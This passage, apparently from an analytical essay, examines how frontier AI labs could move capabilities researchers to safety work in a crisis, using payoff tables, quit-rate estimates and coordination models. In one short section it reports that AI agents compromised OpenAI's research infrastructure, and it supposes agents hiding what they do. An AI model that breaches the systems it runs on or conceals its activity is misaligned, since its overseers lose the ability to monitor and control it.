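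Outside offers also let researchers influence company policy. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Their objections may not have been the only reason.

### A game between two labs

Suppose Lab A and Lab B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to redeploy most of their capabilities researchers. The invented figures below show each lab's gain or loss over two years, in billions of dollars, compared with what would happen if neither redeployed them.

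Each redeployment is worth $3 billion to each lab, because a disaster at either one would bring lawsuits, lost customers and tighter rules for both. Redeploying costs a lab $2 billion in delayed products. If only one lab redeploys, its unwilling staff join the other, which costs the first lab $3 billion and earns the second $3 billion. If both redeploy, neither has capabilities jobs to offer, so those staff stay.

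| | Lab B redeploys | Lab B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A redeploys** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −2, B: 6 |
| **Lab A carries on** | A: 6, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If Lab B redeploys, Lab A gets $6 billion by carrying on and $4 billion by redeploying. If Lab B carries on, Lab A gets nothing by carrying on and loses $2 billion by redeploying. Carrying on is therefore better for Lab A either way, and likewise for Lab B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs carry on and get nothing, although each would have gained $4 billion if both had redeployed.

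The result depends on the assumptions that there are only two labs, that they choose once, and that Lab B has the computers and managers to put Lab A's staff to work immediately. If Lab B couldn't use those staff, it would gain nothing by poaching them. Carrying on while the other lab redeployed would then be worth 3 instead of 6, which is less than the 4 from redeploying together. Each lab would redeploy if it trusted the other to do so, but not otherwise.

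The assumption that fully reverses the result is that the lab that redeploys alone loses valuable staff. Suppose researchers prefer a careful employer, so that the lab gains people worth $2 billion from its rival:

| | Lab B redeploys | Lab B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A redeploys** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 1 |
| **Lab A carries on** | A: 1, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Redeploying is now $3 billion better for each lab, whatever the other does. With these figures, redeploying is worthwhile even for a lab that gains no staff, as long as its staff losses cost it less than $1 billion. That limit is the $3 billion safety benefit minus the $2 billion cost of delay.

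A third firm, Lab C, would weaken the agreement between the first two if it continued capabilities work, because it could hire staff from both who were unwilling to stop. A new company with enough money for computing could do the same.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied a similar problem in which labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the industry's cumulative risk by at least this much:

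Required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. κ measures how strongly finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the threshold would be just r, or 0.25%, because no lab could gain an advantage by hurrying.

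In Gan's scenario, three competing labs each spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share to almost zero, the others cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that made all three cut to almost zero would reduce the risk to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate the value of acting together but are not predictions.

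The labs in Gan's model compete on computing power and never poach staff. Adding poaching would probably make one lab's restraint even less useful, because the others would gain people as it slowed down. Researchers who leave to found another frontier lab may also speed up the whole industry, since the required reduction rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 10.6% with four.

### Non-competes and no-poaching agreements

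California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, makes it unusually easy to join a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar employees from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave. The main exception covers people who sell a business. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that even a narrow non-compete for an ordinary employee is void. Trade secret law still applies, so a researcher could take her skills to a rival but not her lab's code.

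British employers have more control. Courts there enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect interests such as confidential information. Senior staff often have notice periods of several months, and an employer can put them on "garden leave", paying them to stay at home until the notice runs out. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was using non-competes of up to a year for some British staff.

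A long wait before starting at a rival firm makes its offer less attractive, especially in a fast-moving crisis. But the wait can't make anyone do good safety work, and it may leave a skilled person idle when every lab needs help.

In the United States, antitrust law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees, and the companies settled. In a later class action on behalf of about 64,000 workers, Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $415 million. The department warned in 2016 that it could prosecute such agreements as crimes when they weren't part of a legitimate joint project. Juries have acquitted defendants in some of the criminal cases it has since brought, but employees can still sue.

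Labs that simply agreed to stop hiring from each other for 90 days during an emergency would take a serious legal risk, even if they meant well. Each lab could decide independently to stop, but any discussion of that decision with a rival might look like an agreement.

Labs would be safer attaching a narrow hiring limit to a real joint safety project, because a court would then probably weigh the limit's benefits against its harm to workers. Gan notes that the Justice Department's guidance takes this approach to qualifying research ventures and work on common standards. Labs could also ask the department in advance whether it would object. That can take months, but in March 2020 US antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days, and they could do the same in an AI crisis. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against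 antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, but it is unclear whether such an agreement could cover a pause in hiring.

A government rule that froze the same capabilities projects at every lab would achieve much of this without restricting hiring, since no lab could offer work on those projects. It would also be fairer to staff, because a ban on poaching holds down pay and traps people at labs they think are reckless. If labs did suspend hiring, they should at least exempt safety jobs, so that people could still move to a more careful company to do safety work.

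### Researchers who prefer a careful employer

The OpenAI investor who told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers was describing the situation in the second payoff table. This is the opinion of one unnamed person with money at stake in the company. But Axios gives it some support, reporting that top researchers consider whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly, along with money, computing power and the company's chance of leading the field.

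Anthropic's success in hiring and keeping staff fits this view, because the company has long presented itself as the careful lab. But its shares were also rising quickly, and the DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures. The effect of safety reputation alone is hard to estimate from these figures.

A lab's reputation for caution is also easy to damage. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, after they had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, a capabilities researcher considering a move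 to safety work at OpenAI could reasonably worry about how much disagreement the company would tolerate.

A lab's reputation for safety can attract researchers without increasing the amount of safety work. A researcher may join the lab she trusts most and then spend every day making its models better at coding. The lab she leaves also loses someone who might have volunteered for safety work in a crisis, and its remaining staff are on average less willing to switch to it. Redeployment therefore becomes easier at the careful lab and harder at the careless one, which may need it more.

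### How a crisis changes outside offers

A crisis at one lab makes rivals' offers more attractive to almost everyone there. Some, like Ines, want to escape a freeze, while others are angry about the danger and want a safer employer. The lab is most likely to keep the second group if it redeploys researchers quickly and gives safety teams real authority, and it could lose both groups if it delays.

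If the crisis affects the whole industry, the outcome depends on whether rivals stop capabilities work or only admit that there is a problem. A freeze everywhere removed Ines's reason to leave, but if the projects continue, rivals may compete harder for her. Many people in the industry believe AI systems will soon start to improve themselves, and Axios suggested that this could intensify hiring as researchers decide where they want to be. They could see a dangerous new model as proof that self-improvement has begun.

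An industry-wide crisis could also create a market for safety skills. If several labs urgently need people who can monitor RL training, a capabilities researcher who learns to do it will have offers from all of them. She would then risk much less by switching to safety work, though her lab might have to pay more to keep her after training her.

A government-backed slowdown reduces outside offers most, provided it limits capabilities work at every major lab. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. A stricter rule could have a large effect. In Gan's scenario, the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than a year cuts capabilities research from 50% of computing power to 7.7%, which would leave poached researchers far fewer experiments to run.

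Some jobs would remain in countries outside the rule and at companies too small for it to cover. Labs might also keep hiring capabilities researchers during a short slowdown, to be ready when it ended. A fixed end date would encourage this, because a lab would know how long it would have to pay people to wait. If the rule instead lasted until labs met agreed safety conditions, labs would have more reason to have those researchers work on meeting the conditions.

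## The risk that reassigned staff quit

Fear of resignations can stop a redeployment even if nobody quits. Ines's manager might want to move her from coding tasks to safety work but never raise the subject for fear that she would quit.

A lab loses people if reassigned staff quit, but a threat to quit can change its decision before anyone leaves, even if the threat is a bluff. Managers can also fear resignations that nobody has threatened. Their own careers encourage this, because a star researcher leaving after a transfer is much more noticeable than a safety project that never started.

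### What a lab gains and loses by moving 200 people

Suppose a lab orders 200 capabilities researchers to move to safety work, and 20% of them quit. If the 160 who stay are at first half as productive as experienced safety researchers, the lab gains the equivalent of 80 experienced ones. If 70% of the 40 who quit join rivals, those rivals gain 28 researchers.

Safety researchers gained = people moved × (1 − share who quit) × productivity of those who stay

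People rivals gain = people moved × share who quit × share of leavers who join rivals

All of these numbers are invented. The table changes one at a time, halving or doubling it where possible.

| Change | Full-time safety researchers gained | People rivals gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 28 |
| Lab moves 100 people | 40 | 14 |
| Lab moves 400 people | 160 | 56 |
| 10% quit | 90 | 14 |
| 40% quit | 60 | 56 |
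| Those who stay are 25% as productive | 40 | 28 |
| Those who stay are fully productive | 160 | 28 |
| 35% of leavers join rivals | 80 | 14 |
| All leavers join rivals | 80 | 40 |

Productivity affects the amount of safety work more than quitting does. Doubling the quit rate reduces that work by the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers, while halving productivity reduces it by the equivalent of 40. A manager who worries only about resignations may neglect the larger problem of giving people safety work they can do well. The quit rate matters most for how much rivals gain.

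Those who stay also become more productive with time. If they reach full productivity after six months, they average about 94% over two years, or the work of 150 full-time researchers instead of 80. The resignations are permanent, so by then they account for most of the shortfall.

The value of the move depends on how much harm a rival does with each person it gains. If each one offsets the benefit of one full-time safety researcher, the net gain is 52 and would fall to zero if about 42% quit. If each one offsets the benefit of two, the net gain would fall to zero if about 26% quit. Managers who expect half their staff to leave would cancel the move in both cases, even if only a fifth would actually leave.

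The calculation treats everyone as equally valuable, but the people with the best outside offers are probably the most likely to leave. If the 40 leavers were each twice as able as those who stayed, the lab would lose a fifth of the group's members but a third of its ability.

However, the calculation leaves out a benefit. The lab has taken 200 people off capabilities work and rivals have gained only 28, so the industry has 172 fewer people doing it until the lab hires replacements. Someone who wants the whole industry to slow down might accept a high quit rate, though the lab's shareholders probably wouldn't.

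### Departures from OpenAI in early 2026

OpenAI lost several senior people after it moved resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a republished Financial Times report, drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas. One former senior employee described feeling like a "second-class citizen".

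Jerry Tworek, who had led work on models' reasoning, left OpenAI in January after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said its leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the company's existing approach was more promising.

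This was a move towards product work, so it provides little direct evidence of how researchers would respond to a request to make models safe. OpenAI also declined to support the job Tworek wanted, rather than ordering him to do a different one. This shows that a lab can push people off a project without giving an order, and that they may quit even so. It also shows that fear of losing a senior researcher doesn't always change a lab's plans, since OpenAI's leaders kept to theirs and let him leave.

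The other two departures the report names fit the explanation less well. Andrea Vallone, who went to Anthropic, had reportedly been given the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested OpenAI was abandoning impartial research for work that promoted the company. Mark Chen denied that OpenAI was retreating from exploratory work and said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. A quit rate can't be calculated from three departures without a count of how many people the change affected.

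### Meta's draft of engineers

Meta came much closer to ordering a mass redeployment. In April 2026 it began moving top software engineers from across the company into a new unit, Applied AI, as part of a reorganisation before layoffs, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). The Guardian reported that Meta first invited people to volunteer and later told them "Transfers aren't optional".

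The unit grew to roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers, who wrote coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models couldn't yet solve. Most learned of their transfer from an unexpected email, and those who refused had to leave the company. Staff called it "the draft". About six weeks later Meta told them it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI, which cited a Business Insider report.

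By then the unit was in open revolt, and even Meta's technology chief had called the reorganisation "atrocious", according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, described a senior engineer who disliked his new assignment so much that he decided to take a lower-paid job at Google. Meta offered him a large grant of shares to stay, but he left after he showed the offer to Google and Google beat it.

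Gergely spoke to seven senior engineers who had received offers like this when they resigned. The grants ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million and vested over three years or more. Three engineers Gergely learned about had offers from Anthropic. Two turned down Meta's grant, and the third accepted it but left for Anthropic a month later, giving up the shares. At those prices, keeping 200 people would cost a lab roughly $80 million to $200 million, and some would leave anyway.

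These accounts come mostly from people who were leaving or thinking about it, so they can't show what share of the drafted engineers quit. Meta also laid off 10% of its staff in May. Gergely found that engineers who had not been moved were looking for jobs too, and one had put his chance of being laid off at 50%. Some of the departures were therefore unrelated to the transfers, and the 20% in the redeployment example remains a guess.

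The work also differs from safety research. An experienced engineer may see writing puzzles for a model as a demotion, and Meta's staff suspected that they were training their own replacements. A frontier lab could offer reassigned researchers harder problems and a better reason for working on them. But a lab in a hurry could easily transfer people as Meta did, without asking managers whom they could spare. Some of Meta's teams lost the only people who understood their systems.

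The staff draft was disruptive, but Gergely credits it with allowing Meta to restart its work on coding models and release Muse Spark, which ranked seventh in one comparison of AI models. So an unpopular order can still produce useful work, at least for a while.

The case also shows that unrest among staff can restrain managers. Reuters found that Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round of layoffs the night before the first, when employees were already in revolt, according to an extract in another issue of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The revolt may not have been the only reason, as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) attributes the collapse of the wider plan partly to AI tools that worked less well than Meta had hoped.

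### The ultimatum of November 2023

The best-known threat to quit a frontier lab came after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

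Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs to Altman, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and anyone else who wanted to come. Its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary within a day of Altman's dismissal. Microsoft also planned to take over the equity of employees who moved, which one co-founder estimated would have cost about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*.

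The board was at first willing to test whether employees would really quit, but it reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal and then signed the staff letter, testified in 2026 that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Helen Toner, another director, testified that Microsoft's offer had made the threat to quit much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

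Business Insider later reported that most of the signatories had no wish to work for Microsoft and that their threat to resign was a bluff. Some had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's summary. The letter didn't commit them to leaving, since they wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to the text Money Central reproduced.

This kind of bluff can work even if the board doesn't fully believe it. If losing nearly all the staff would be ten times as bad as giving in, the board is better off giving in whenever it thinks the chance of a mass exit is above 10%. Each employee risks little by signing once most colleagues have signed, because the company can hardly punish 97% of its workforce. A job offer for everybody also removes the worry that one might resign and find that the others have stayed.

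Employees also had a lot of money at stake in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) judged that the sale would almost certainly fail without Altman. Even staff who didn't care who ran the company had a strong reason to want him back, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many were loyal to him or objected to the board's conduct. The pending sale also made carrying out the threat expensive. Employees doubted whether Microsoft would match their pay, according to Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider report.

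Researchers facing redeployment would find it harder to copy this. An order to reassign 200 people gives them different interests from colleagues whose jobs are unchanged, and some of the 200 will welcome it. They would need an employer willing to hire them as a group, and a rival might do so if the crisis affected only their own lab. They would also need a shared grievance as simple as the dismissal of a popular chief executive. Unsold shares could provide one, for example at Anthropic while its lock-up lasts.

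Researchers could use the same threat in favour of safety. If most of them said they would leave unless their lab moved people to safety work, managers would face the problem the board faced in 2023, but this time they would lose staff by carrying on as before. Staff have applied smaller amounts of collective pressure for years. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites their protests against military contracts and demands for whistleblower protection, and argues that they could also ask for a seat on the board or a formal council to advise executives.

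### Do AI agents make staff easier to lose?

Scarce staff could become less powerful if AI agents do more of the research. The Brookings essay, written in early 2025, quotes one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but adds that the number had since grown.

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer workdays than humans. OpenAI also believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

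The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output. An agent can run all day on an idea that fails. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

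The figures also support the opposite view, that the people who direct the agents become harder to replace. Suppose 20 researchers run a lab's RL programme, and agents then let five do the same work. The other 15 lose most of their bargaining power, but each of the five now directs a fifth of the programme instead of a twentieth, so losing one does four times as much damage. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

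Spending on agents is already very uneven. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of computing a day on them, while a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Heavy users may direct far more useful work, or they may just run expensive experiments, so a researcher's spending is only a rough sign of how much their departure would hurt the lab.

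The five researchers' leverage depends largely on how quickly someone else could take over their work. When a researcher resigns, the lab keeps the agents, the code and the records of earlier experiments. If one of the other fifteen researchers could learn to direct the agents in a month, the five would have little more leverage than anyone else. If the skill is mainly judgement about which ideas will work, built up over years, the five could probably block almost any plan to move them. In that case, agents would make it harder for a lab to redeploy the few researchers who matter most, even while making it easier to redeploy the rest.

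A lab could also move its AI agents to safety work. They have no shares or reputations to protect, and OpenAI expects an automated researcher to be able to do safety research too. This would help most when the agents are not the source of the danger. If the crisis is that agents hide what they do, people have to check their work, and a lab that has let those people go will be short of staff to do it.

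On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran code for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. RL training fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. Kahn reported that Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. If Pachocki is right, people who can monitor agents will gain leverage even as other researchers lose it, and a move to safety work would look less like a sacrifice.

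### How a crisis changes the risk of quitting

An order to move to safety work is hardest to enforce when the danger is visible but nobody has acknowledged it. Researchers may see the order as a punishment, and rival labs are still hiring. Outside offers become much less attractive only if every lab stops the same projects.

The next table applies invented quit rates to the same 200 researchers, again assuming that those who stay are half as productive at first.

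| Kind of crisis | Share who quit | Share of leavers who join rivals | Full-time safety researchers gained | People rivals gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but unacknowledged | 40% | 80% | 60 | 64 |
| Acknowledged at one lab | 25% | 90% | 75 | 45 |
| Acknowledged everywhere, with capabilities projects frozen | 5% | 20% | 95 | 2 |

The lab gets a useful amount of safety work even in the worst row. The gain to rivals changes most, falling from 64 people to 2. A lab that worries mainly about helping its rivals therefore has good reason to wait for them to acknowledge the crisis, though the danger may grow in the meantime.

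A manager who orders an unpopular transfer normally has to explain any resignations that follow. But once everyone accepts that the danger is real, a manager who left 200 people on capabilities work has more to explain than one who lost some staff by moving them. Staff may also quit because the lab is doing too little about the danger. Several senior safety and ethics staff left OpenAI in the summer of 2026 as concern about its models grew, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

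Even in an industry-wide crisis, some researchers who have sold their shares may retire. Rivals gain nothing from that, but the lab loses people who could have done safety work.

### Orders and volunteers

Asking for volunteers avoids most resignations, since people who don't want to move can stay. Suppose the lab asks the same 200 researchers and 40% agree. Because they chose their projects, they start at 70% of an experienced colleague's productivity instead of 50%. The lab gains the equivalent of 56 full-time safety researchers and loses nobody. Ordering all 200 to move would have added the equivalent of 80, but 40 people would have quit. About 57% of the researchers would have to volunteer to match the order's gain.

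Volunteers may not have the skills the lab needs. If the only three engineers who understand the RL monitoring system want to stay on capabilities work, fifty volunteers from other teams won't quickly replace them. The lab could order those three to move and negotiate with each of them separately, which is far cheaper than offering everyone retention grants.

Asking also helps managers estimate how many reassigned researchers would quit. In the earlier example, a hundred willing researchers stayed on capabilities work because their managers expected one in ten to quit and never asked. A confidential survey would have revealed the mistake. Its results would be imperfect, because people can promise to help in a crisis and then change their minds, or threaten to quit and then stay. Asking about particular projects would probably produce more honest answers than asking whether someone cares about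 safety.

Meta asked for volunteers and then made the transfers compulsory, which may have made the order harder to accept. If a lab intends to order people to move when too few volunteer, it should say so at the start, including how many people it needs and by when. Otherwise, staff will take its next request for volunteers as a warning that compulsory transfers will follow.

### Permanent moves and fixed terms

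A researcher gives up less by moving if the term is fixed. Six months away from coding tasks won't make Ines's knowledge obsolete, and a guaranteed return means she doesn't have to decide now what to do with the rest of her career. It also gives her less reason to accept a rival's offer, since she could have her old job back before she had settled into a new one.

Suppose 20% of 200 reassigned staff would quit after a permanent order, but only 5% would quit if the reassignment were limited to six months. Suppose also that people start at half productivity and improve steadily to full productivity by the end of the six months. Each person who stays then does 4.5 months' worth of safety work in that time. The 190 who stay under the fixed term do 855 months' worth in total, compared with 720 from the 160 who stay under the permanent order. In a short emergency, the fixed term therefore keeps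 more staff and produces more safety work.

The advantage of fixed terms disappears if the danger lasts. Over two years, the 160 people on permanent moves would do about 3,600 months of work. Those on fixed terms would have gone back to capabilities work just as they became fully useful, and the lab would have to train another group. One compromise is to let each person choose after six months whether to return or stay, with a payment for anyone who completes the term. Many of those who found safety work dull would return to capabilities work, but by then some people would have discovered that they liked safety work.

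A reassigned researcher has to believe that the lab will keep its promise to let her return. Managers may extend her time on safety work because the danger hasn't passed, or fill her old position while she is away. A written right to return to the same level and pay would help, and the lab could name a date after which it needs her consent to extend the reassignment. It can't honestly guarantee her the same project, because it may have to stop that project.

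## How shared acknowledgement of a crisis changes individual choices

Even with a fixed term and a guaranteed return, Ines may see little point in moving to safety work if nobody else does. She could be very worried about the lab's next model and still be right that her transfer alone would barely slow its development.

Many lab staff seem to be worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Whether worried staff change jobs depends partly on what they expect their colleagues to do.

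### Free riding and coordination

Suppose a lab has 100 capabilities researchers, all worried about a disaster. Each one who moves to safety work makes a disaster slightly less likely, and every researcher values that reduction in risk at $2,000, whoever moves. A researcher who moves loses pay, standing and enjoyment worth $50,000 to them. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, how much better or worse off Ines, one of the researchers, would be than if nobody moved.

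| | The other 99 move | The other 99 stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines moves** | 150 | −48 |
| **Ines stays** | 198 | 0 |

Each researcher would be $150,000 better off if all 100 moved. But staying is worth $48,000 more to Ines whatever the others do, and the same is true for everyone else, so nobody moves. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each person does best by benefiting from other people's transfers without making one. Telling the researchers that their colleagues are worried too would not help, because Ines would stay even if she were certain that the other 99 were leaving. The lab would have to change the payoffs, for example by covering more than $48,000 of her costs.

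Now suppose the personal cost of moving depends on how many people do it. Ines still loses $50,000 if she moves alone. But if everyone else moves, safety becomes the respected place to work and nobody is left on her old project, so she personally gains $30,000 by moving.

| | The other 99 move | The other 99 stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines moves** | 230 | −48 |
| **Ines stays** | 198 | 0 |

This is a coordination problem. Ines wants to move if the others do and to stay if they don't. The lab could settle into everyone moving or everyone staying, since nobody gains by being the only one to switch. If she thinks her colleagues will either all move or all stay, she should move once she thinks the chance that they move is above 60%.

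Acknowledging a crisis openly can help with both problems. It can change what colleagues admire, which makes the first table more like the second. It can also raise Ines's estimate of how many others will move. But it won't do much for a researcher whose main loss is money, because her colleagues' opinions don't replace her share grants.

A lab could find out roughly which problem it has by asking researchers, in confidence, whether they would move if most of their team did. Those who say yes are waiting for one another. Those who say no may be free riding, or they may think capabilities work does more good.

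### What open acknowledgement adds to private belief

Suppose Ines and a colleague, Leila, each read the alarming logs alone. Both are worried, but neither knows that the other is. If a friend tells Leila how Ines feels, Leila still has no reason to think Ines knows that she is worried too, so she can't count on Ines to expect her support. Something is common knowledge when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

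Nobody can think through an endless list, but a public event makes doing so unnecessary. If Ines and Leila hear the logs discussed in the same meeting, each can see the other listening, and the rest of the list follows. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, participants watched videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or while both were hidden. The researchers then asked whether it was reasonable to say the guards held beliefs about each other's beliefs nested 18 levels deep. 89.5% of participants agreed when the guards had seen each other, compared with 17.5% when they had been hidden.

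The same paper describes earlier experiments on whether this affects people's choices. Participants imagined being one of two hunters who could either catch smaller prey alone or meet to catch a large animal that neither could catch alone. They were more likely to risk meeting when a public smoke signal announced the large animal than when a series of one-way messages did.

These were imaginary situations with little at stake, and a researcher deciding about her career will think harder. The 17.5% is also a reason for caution, because some people assume knowledge is shared when it isn't. A manager who has emailed the logs to 100 people separately may believe the lab has acknowledged the problem, while each recipient still wonders what the others think of it.

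Ines doesn't need to be certain about her colleagues. *Beyond unison*, a paper on how people make music together, explains that groups can behave almost as if they had common knowledge when everyone thinks a fact is very likely, thinks it very likely that everyone else does, and so on. A company-wide meeting could therefore be enough, even if a few people miss it.

Conversations within a team may not be enough to create shared acknowledgement of a crisis. In a lab of 100 researchers, one could have lunch with the same five worried colleagues every day and still not know what the other 94 think. *Does communication help people coordinate?* reports experiments in which participants often changed their decisions when messages contradicted them, but local discussion conveyed too little about the whole group to improve coordination. Messages that reached everybody did improve it.

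### People who hide their real views

Ines's colleagues may also be concealing their opinions. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, developed a theory of such concealment to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, for example, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later.

Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they declare to others. They choose what to declare by weighing two things:

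Value of a public position = reputation it brings + comfort of being honest about one's real view

The formula leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one person has negligible influence on that. The reputation someone gains by joining the opposition grows with the number of people they expect to find there. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government at first. The opposition grows to include everybody if people come to expect that more than 20% will join it, and shrinks back to nothing if they expect fewer.

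In a variation on this example, a fifth of the population privately wants everything the opposition stands for, and still nobody speaks up. In Kuran's model, worsening discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but can't start one by itself. If enough people really are discontented, news of how many have been hiding their views can set it off.

If lab staff behave similarly, a second set of frightening logs might make everyone more worried without leading anyone to request a transfer. A confidential poll could do more, if the lab published the totals. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter may have had some of this effect, since Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the signatures as evidence that support was stronger than people had thought.

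*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% figure overstates how many stayed silent about safety. A marketing agency ran the survey, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than frontier lab researchers.

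Contracts can discourage openness too. Google DeepMind staff petitioned their managers to remove a clause that bars them from criticising the company even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google said it had no plans to enforce the clause against former employees and had begun leaving it out of new contracts. It hadn't changed the old ones, though, and even an unenforced clause can keep a cautious person quiet.

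People may also stay silent because they aren't afraid. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with apocalyptic scenarios. If most of a lab's staff think the danger is small, a poll would reveal that and could make the worried minority feel more alone.

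Kuran's theory is also hard to test, because hidden opinions are hard to observe until people reveal them. A sudden revolution could mean that people had been concealing their views, or that many of them quickly changed their minds. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer model of the theory that, with some refinements, produces rare but sweeping cascades. The model shows that the mechanism could work, but not how often it does in practice.

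### Granovetter's threshold model

In Kuran's examples, people face the same pressures and differ only in what they privately want. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, started instead with each person's threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will join them. The threshold combines everything that counts for or against joining, so two people can have the same threshold for quite different reasons.

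Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

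He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

The same arithmetic applies to researchers deciding whether to ask for a transfer. At Lab A, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, so one request leads to another until all 100 capabilities researchers have asked to move to safety work. Lab B is identical except that the researcher with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, so only one person ever asks. The average threshold is 49.5 at Lab A and 49.51 at Lab B. A survey of attitudes would find no difference, yet outsiders would conclude that only Lab A's staff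 cared about safety.

For any set of thresholds, one can work out the result by repeating a single step:

Share who have asked by next week = share whose threshold is no higher than the share who have asked by this week

The process stops when the two shares are equal.

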